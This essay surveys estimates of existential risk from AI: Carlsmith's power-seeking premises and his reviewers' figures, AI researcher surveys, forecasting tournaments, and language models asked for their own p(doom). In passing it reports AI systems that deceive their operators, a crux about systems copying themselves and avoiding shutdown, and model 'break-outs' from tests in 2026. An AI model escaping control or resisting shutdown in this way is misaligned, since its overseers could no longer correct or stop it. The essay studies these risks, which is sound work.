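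Carlsmith accepted a narrower form of the objection, that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system lacking one or more of the three properties might still seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He did not count disasters in which people misuse an obedient AI, or in which a misaligned system does fatal harm without seeking power. Lifland put the risk from Carlsmith's scenario at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40%.

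### Ranges instead of single numbers

The essay contestant who surveyed 42 people argued that single numbers mislead in a different way. The averages of their answers implied a risk between 10% and 50%. But when he allowed for the wide spread in those answers, his best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI fell to 1.6%, and he concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

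This can happen without anyone becoming less worried. Suppose that disaster needs three steps, and that each step's chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are eight equally likely combinations. In seven of them the risk is below 9%, and in the eighth, where all three steps are at 90%, it is 73%. The average over all eight is 12.5%, the same as multiplying three 50% chances. So using ranges makes the typical case look safer but leaves the average unchanged, as long as the steps are independent. If a high chance at one step tends to go with high chances at the others, the average rises.

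A government deciding now how much to spend on prevention should use the average, because it cannot tell which combination applies. The ranges are a good reason to fund research that would help it find out.

### The same person, a year later

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published a calculation of this kind in June 2025 and repeated it in August 2026. He used a list of eleven claims compiled by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk. The claims include that AGI is not coming soon and that intelligence brings moral goodness. Shapira holds that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them.

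Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, combined his answers into a 30.63% risk by 2040. He then reduced this to 2.76% by multiplying it by three adjustments for outside evidence: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters gave very low figures, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried.

His later post gives the 2025 figure as 3.38% because he had revised the original within two weeks. He told Shapira in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* that he had cut the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15% because of an Anthropic paper on misbehaving AI agents. That raised the risk before adjustments to about 37.5%. By the end of the conversation he had also made the adjustments smaller, and his estimate was 8%.

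Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, started from a risk of 42.22%. He had become more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040 and less hopeful that intelligence brings goodness. He was more optimistic only about the chance that people would catch and stop a dangerous AI, which he raised from 20% to 30% because recent incidents had given warning and people were paying attention. His views on whether alignment is solvable had not changed.

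The larger change was in how he used outside evidence. He dropped the adjustment for failed prophecies of doom, partly because nobody would be left to record a correct one. He also dropped the adjustment for calm insiders, because many were no longer calm. He now averaged the superforecasters' estimate of 0.88% with his own of 42.22%, weighting theirs at 60% and his at 40%, and got 17.42%.

If he had kept the 2025 adjustments, his new answers would have produced 3.8%. Under the old method, then, what he had learned about AI accounts for less than half a point of the 14-point rise, and the change of method accounts for nearly all the rest. The old adjustments multiply to 0.09, so they would have kept his answer at or below 9% even if he had been certain of doom before applying them. He had also called them "Bayes factors", but he multiplied the probability by them instead of the odds. Using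 the odds, the correct method, gives 5.1% for the revised 2025 calculation.

For the new method, Robins averaged answers to two different questions, since the superforecasters' 0.88% was for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. He acknowledged that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary. Before writing the first post, he had believed the risk was between 1% and 5%, and his calculation gave a figure in the middle of that range. He denied working backwards from the answer and said his intuition already reflected the same considerations. Even if he didn't work backwards, a calculation that can be adjusted this freely does little to correct his initial intuition.

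### Where the reviewers part company

Carlsmith's twelve invited reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Their lowest estimate was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The highest, from Soares, was more than 77%, nearly four million times as high. Six of the twelve gave estimates of 2% or less. The table lists the reviewers who answered in roughly the form Carlsmith used, with Carlsmith and the superforecasters for comparison.

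| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damaging failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
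| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
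| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimated 2%, but for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070. The engineer thought someone very probably would, but expected early warnings to prevent any trillion-dollar failure. Aschenbrenner's overall estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's, though they gave the same answers on incentives, alignment difficulty and damaging failures. They disagreed about timing, whether people could regain control, and how bad it would be if they did not.

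The superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith is also narrower than it looks, and is mostly about what would happen after a trillion-dollar disaster. They were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises, and their medians imply about a 10% chance of such a disaster, close to his 14%. But Carlsmith gave it a 40% chance of growing into permanent disempowerment, and they gave it 5%. A careful study of how governments and companies recover from a large AI failure might bring their estimates closer together, but another argument about when AGI will arrive would do little. Carlsmith read their reasons and moved only slightly towards them, partly because their record on such long-range questions is less proven.

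Thorstad's tiny total comes mainly from his 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. In his review he asked for a more positive argument that capable systems would seek power at all. He has since examined the leading defences of that claim in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) and found none that supports a version strong enough for the argument to work. If he is right, Carlsmith's premises need better support than they have. But an unestablished claim can still be true, so the lack of a good argument for it does not by itself justify a figure as low as 0.1%.

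*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches the claims it examines to Carlsmith's premises. This is a sensible use of the premises, because researchers can see from them which questions to investigate, and Thorstad and Carlsmith can see that they should be arguing about whether capable systems tend to seek power. But the list of premises provides no evidence on that question, and there is no accepted theory for turning experimental results from present systems into a probability for much more capable ones.

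## Asking thousands of AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The median answer was 5%. Joseph Carlsmith had arrived at the same number two years earlier, but the researchers gave their estimates directly and did not have to explain them. Surveys like this can help settle whether only a few well-known people worry about extinction, though they cannot show why people disagree.

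### The questions and the answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered each of them $50, or a reward of equal value, to answer questions that took about 16 minutes. Of these, 2,778 (15%) responded. The survey was the third in a series that began in 2016 and, as far as Grace and colleagues know, the largest of AI researchers up to then.

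Nearly all respondents answered one general question about how "high-level machine intelligence" would affect humanity in the long run, assuming it will exist at some point. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each respondent also got a more direct question, chosen at random from three. The first was how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The second specified a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third repeated the first with a limit of 100 years. A preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the answers to each version.

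| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

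Only the third question has a time limit, so the 5% from the first question isn't comparable to Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" for the next ten years.

In the first row, the mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%. The median, halfway along the ordered list, is 5%. The mean is 16%, and three-quarters of it comes from the last two people. If the last person answered 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 10% and the median would stay at 5%.

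A journalist can therefore truthfully report that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, using the median, or at 16%, using the mean. The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is closer to what a government would want if it thought every respondent equally likely to be right, but that is a strong assumption, since nobody has ever checked the accuracy of their forecasts of such things.

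### Hope and fear in the same people

On the general question, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. The median probability was 10% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad", and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least that chance to an extremely good one.

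Their views on policy were just as mixed. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% chose a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. But 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. A slight majority thought people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Someone can believe this and still put the chance of extinction at 5%, for instance if they think the public fears the wrong things.

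Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. So many of these researchers doubted the same step in Carlsmith's argument that David Thorstad did.

### How much the wording matters

The group asked about loss of control (second row of the table) gave a higher median and mean probability than the group asked about AI advances in general (first row). This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. No individual gave contradictory answers, since each person saw only one version of the question. Judging by the published spread of the answers, a gap this large between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A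 likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture.

The mean in the bottom row was 9%, lower than the 16.2% for the first question, even though "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction and respondents were told to assume that very capable machines would exist. Both differences should have raised the answer. But respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and people who do that tend to give some to each.

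Wording had much larger effects when the survey asked about dates. One group estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible. Another estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than humans. The two are nearly the same event, because a job consists of tasks. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116, or 69 years later, for full automation of labor.

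Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, although the question told them to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked. They describe the later date as one that also requires economic deployment.

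The forecasts varied even with the form of the answer. Some respondents named the year when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and they put it 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied that the 50% point was 34 years away.

The effect can be greater still for very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave answers that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher figures, which is some reason to doubt that more practice with rare events would lower researchers' estimates that much. But nobody tried the experiment on them, so the 5% might have been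 considerably lower if the question had begun with the odds of dying in a plane crash.

### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the people invited did not respond, and if they think differently from those who did, the results misrepresent the field. Of those who answered the first question, 47% gave a probability of 10% or more. Among everyone invited, that share could be anywhere from 7%, if every non-respondent would have given less than 10%, to 92%, if every non-respondent would have given at least 10%.

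Grace and colleagues tried to reduce and measure non-response bias. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views on extinction, though it did link to earlier surveys that recipients could have looked up. They then used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as people in general. Women, about a tenth of either group, were also under-represented. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with people's forecasts, and seniority made little difference to the chance they gave an extremely bad outcome. Correcting for these differences would therefore probably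 not change the results much.

Such checks cannot detect a difference in opinion between two people with the same job and a similar publication record. The best evidence that such differences did not skew the survey is that only 10% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A survey dominated by people with a cause would have had more of them. A group this small can shift the mean more than the median. If its answers averaged 50% (an invented figure), removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 12% but hardly change the median.

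A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a similar pattern. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from two leading conferences, and about a fifth took part. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work. Respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

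Even if everyone answered, a survey would measure only opinion in the field. Nearly half of more than a thousand published researchers put the probability of extinction at 10% or more, which makes it hard to dismiss the fear as a fringe belief but doesn't show that experts agree doom is coming. The respondents are experts in building AI, but whether a dangerous system ends in catastrophe also depends on how companies, armies and governments behave, and a specialist in computer vision may know no more about that than anyone else. Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual errors, as Grace and colleagues note, but it does not correct an error that most of the respondents share. Superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than the researchers did.

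### Earlier surveys and a missing one

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller put similar questions to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The groups' combined median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, close to the 2023 survey's estimate of 2047. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reprints their letter to the 100 most cited people in AI. They warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and urged even people who thought the exercise futile to reply. But they also announced that Bostrom would use the answers in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have put off the people they were trying to persuade, so the vague invitation of 2023 was an improvement.

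Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids some of the trouble with wording. Between the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. By the third survey, about 14 months later and after the release of ChatGPT, it had moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys.

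An earlier arrival leaves less time to learn how to control these machines, so one would expect the second number to have changed along with the first. Researchers may also have become more hopeful about control, so that the two effects cancelled out. Many people may also write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", much as Geoffrey Hinton uses 10% to convey a warning. If so, the figure will change only when people feel very differently, not in response to small changes in the evidence.

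AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Katja Grace wrote in the organization's *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but its blog still had no post about them in May 2026. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, also treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The best-known figures for what AI researchers think therefore date from 2023, seven months after GPT-4 was released.

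The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer project, surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, so readers can track changes in the panel's views. The panel has also had trouble with wording. The organisers' announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panellists had actually predicted how many of their fellow panellists would later choose that description, and the organisers corrected the summary after a reader objected.

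### Catastrophes smaller than extinction

Three studies published in 2026 produced figures above 5%, each for a different reason. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk, from false information to AI-assisted weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds of this should remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions, without letting the most senior expert decide the outcome.

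The experts divided their probabilities among five levels of severity for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations took no further measures against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With "pragmatic mitigations" (the study's term), five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

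Readers who take "catastrophic" to mean extinction will badly misread these results. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000. The financial threshold is even lower. By the comparison Carlsmith used, Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. An expert could expect several such catastrophes by 2030 and still think extinction practically impossible.

The 24 figures are also hard to combine. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely within five years. But the categories overlap. An engineered pandemic, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If most of the experts had the same few disasters in mind for every category, the overall chance might be little more than 20%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The percentages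 are more useful for ranking the risks, which was the purpose of the study.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. They surveyed the audience before and after the event, and could match both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people present. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results for those 89.

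Before Soares spoke, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range. Most of the gap between this and the researchers' 5% probably comes from who attends a lecture with such a title. Kestin and Soares had also changed the AI Impacts question by asking people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and by replacing the blank space for a number with seven ranges. The lowest range was "under 5%" and the middle one was 40–60%, so an undecided person who chose the middle would have reported about a 50% chance.

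After the event the median was in the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. People also became more confident in their answers.

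Soares and Kestin acknowledge that people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. There was also no comparison group that heard a different speaker. Still, estimates rose by an average of 12 percentage points among people who were nearly new to the subject, after about an hour of talk, which suggests that people hold such estimates loosely at first. An equally able optimist might have lowered their estimates.

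### The same question put to language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first AI Impacts question, word for word. He ran every query five times and averaged the answers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

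The models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because developers train the models on much of the same text. That text includes a great many articles about p(doom) and quite possibly the AI Impacts results themselves. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like appear in 18% of the explanations that came with the answers. Ten per cent also lies between the researchers' median and their mean, about where one would expect a blend of published figures to fall. Developers then train their models further to give measured answers, which probably removes the extremes.

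The models' prompt contained the researchers' question, but it also went on to describe four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, with examples such as engineered pathogens and systems that deceive their operators. The models had to say which was most likely, and in 88% of cases they chose loss of control. Researchers who were asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities than those who were not, so the list may have raised the models' figures too.

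Kauk leaves open the possibility that some models' answers partly reflect knowledge of what such systems can do. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. But if growing ability were the cause, one might expect newer models to give higher figures than older ones, and they did not. Letting a model reason for longer also barely changed its estimate. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to test whether it still arrives at a similar number. For now, a person who asks a chatbot for its p(doom) will probably get an answer close to 10%, with little sign of how widely the researchers behind such figures disagree.

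## The forecasting tournament that failed to produce agreement

A survey respondent can give a probability of extinction in a few seconds, without hearing a counterargument or facing a penalty for a careless answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions, ran a tournament meant to correct these faults. It brought experts together with superforecasters, gave them four months to argue, and offered money for accuracy and persuasion. The two groups still disagreed about AI at the end.

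### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next the organisers put experts and superforecasters in the same teams, and in the last stage they showed each team another team's arguments. Participants had to write down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

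The questions on AI distinguished between two outcomes. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
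| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. This less worried quarter gave lower estimates than the typical superforecaster, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

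Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and the tournament's experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Even so, the AI experts' estimate of 3% was below the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, though the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment.

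Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance, but they put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at only 0.074%. Taken at face value, their medians imply that about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes.

Some of the debate was about how anything could kill so many people. Sceptics said that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that it might kill them without trying to, for example by cooling the planet to suit its computers or by using up resources that people need. Some added that a dangerous AI might need to succeed only once.

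Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even under this shared assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises showed much the same pattern.

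The two groups did largely agree about priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds. Some blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their team was a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

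Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation: forecasters may have looked for evidence that supported what they already believed. This might have kept them from moving closer together over four months, as impartial forecasters should have, especially if a wrong forecast wouldn't embarrass them for decades. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

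But honest people might also have failed to agree because they had little evidence to exchange. Two people who start from different assumptions have little reason to change their forecasts if they hear only arguments that neither can test. It is hard to tell this apart from stubbornness using the tournament's results, because the forecasts would stay the same in both cases.

### Paying people to predict one another

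Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay a forecaster, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used a method called reciprocal scoring, which works as follows:

1. Each participant gives their own probability that the event will happen.
2. They also predict what the experts and the superforecasters will answer.
3. The organisers compare these predictions with the answers that each group actually gave, and the closest predictions earn the highest scores.

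The organisers can do all this as soon as the forecasts are in. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why the method might reward accuracy. Suppose you have to guess what a group of strangers will say and can't talk to them. If you believe they are all trying hard to find the right answer, your best guess is the right answer.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions whose outcomes they could check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule, which rewarded them based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. Reciprocal scoring has also done well at predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, which can never be fully known because nobody sees what would have happened under a different policy.

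Narayanan and Kapoor accept these results but doubt that they apply to AI extinction. AI as Normal Technology explains that the method assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to predict one another than by seeking it. Effort helps if there is evidence to find, as there was about Covid-19, but there may be very little about AI extinction.

The second assumption became weaker once the institute published its results. Anyone who enters a similar tournament now can look up the earlier medians of 3% and 0.38% and predict that each group will give similar answers. If participants also keep their own answers close to the published ones, the new medians will match the old and appear to confirm them, even if nobody thought about AI at all.

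In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts were less worried than the rest. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This is a reason to favour the lower figures if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well.

This is a weak reason, because the top fifth of AI experts was five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their friends would say.

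The method could still be useful over shorter periods. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead would save a great many lives in expectation.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and more discussion. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about one. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. At the start, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% in the concerned group.

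The experts spent a median of 31 hours on the project and the superforecasters 80, reading new material and discussing it with people from the other side, according to Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group's final median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Each group had moved towards the other by about a fifth of its original figure, but the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high.

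Participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would have answers by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence by 2030 would reassure the concerned group. But even one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

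The break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 come close to what this crux describes, though a model that escapes from a test may not be able to keep itself running afterwards. It would be useful to ask the same 22 people whether they have changed their minds.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises that some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe from AI within the next 1,000 years. The institute asked both groups about a broader set of bad outcomes over that period, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement about 2100 was therefore about speed. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, leaving people time to respond.

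The sceptics also put less trust in long theoretical arguments about machines that nobody has built. A sceptic may find no mistake in such an argument and still give it little weight, because many clever arguments about the future have turned out to be wrong. The concerned participants thought machines more capable than people would be so different from anything before them that the past would be a poor guide. Vox reported that each group thought the other had to prove its case. Another 80 hours of reading about AI would probably not settle that, because the groups disagreed about how to reason when the past offers no close comparison.

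### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions about the next few years. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts on those questions with the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

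| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
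| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone would be weak evidence of bad forecasting. The evidence is stronger because all four forecasts erred in the same direction, but the four outcomes all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other assuming current trends would continue. Combining forecasts improved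 accuracy considerably, but even the group medians did not beat the rule that extended current trends.

The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, so the data do not support the conclusion that superforecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction. Superforecasters who now expect AGI sooner have a reason to raise their estimates, but their own answers in 2022 suggest that this alone would raise them only to about 1%.

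The same result also undermines the argument that superforecasters' low estimates deserve extra weight because of their record. Liam Robins gave their estimate 60% of the weight in his 2026 calculation. On these questions, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, and on AI they were less accurate. Even an excellent record on ordinary questions would be weak evidence of accuracy on rare catastrophes.

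More of the questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others concern AI's effect on the economy, including how many people are still in the labour force. The answers may reveal more about AI's influence on the world than test scores do.

### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel holds monthly surveys instead. Its experts include economists as well as computer scientists, according to its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

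In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters again rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved.

The superforecasters had come to expect AGI sooner than the experts did. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

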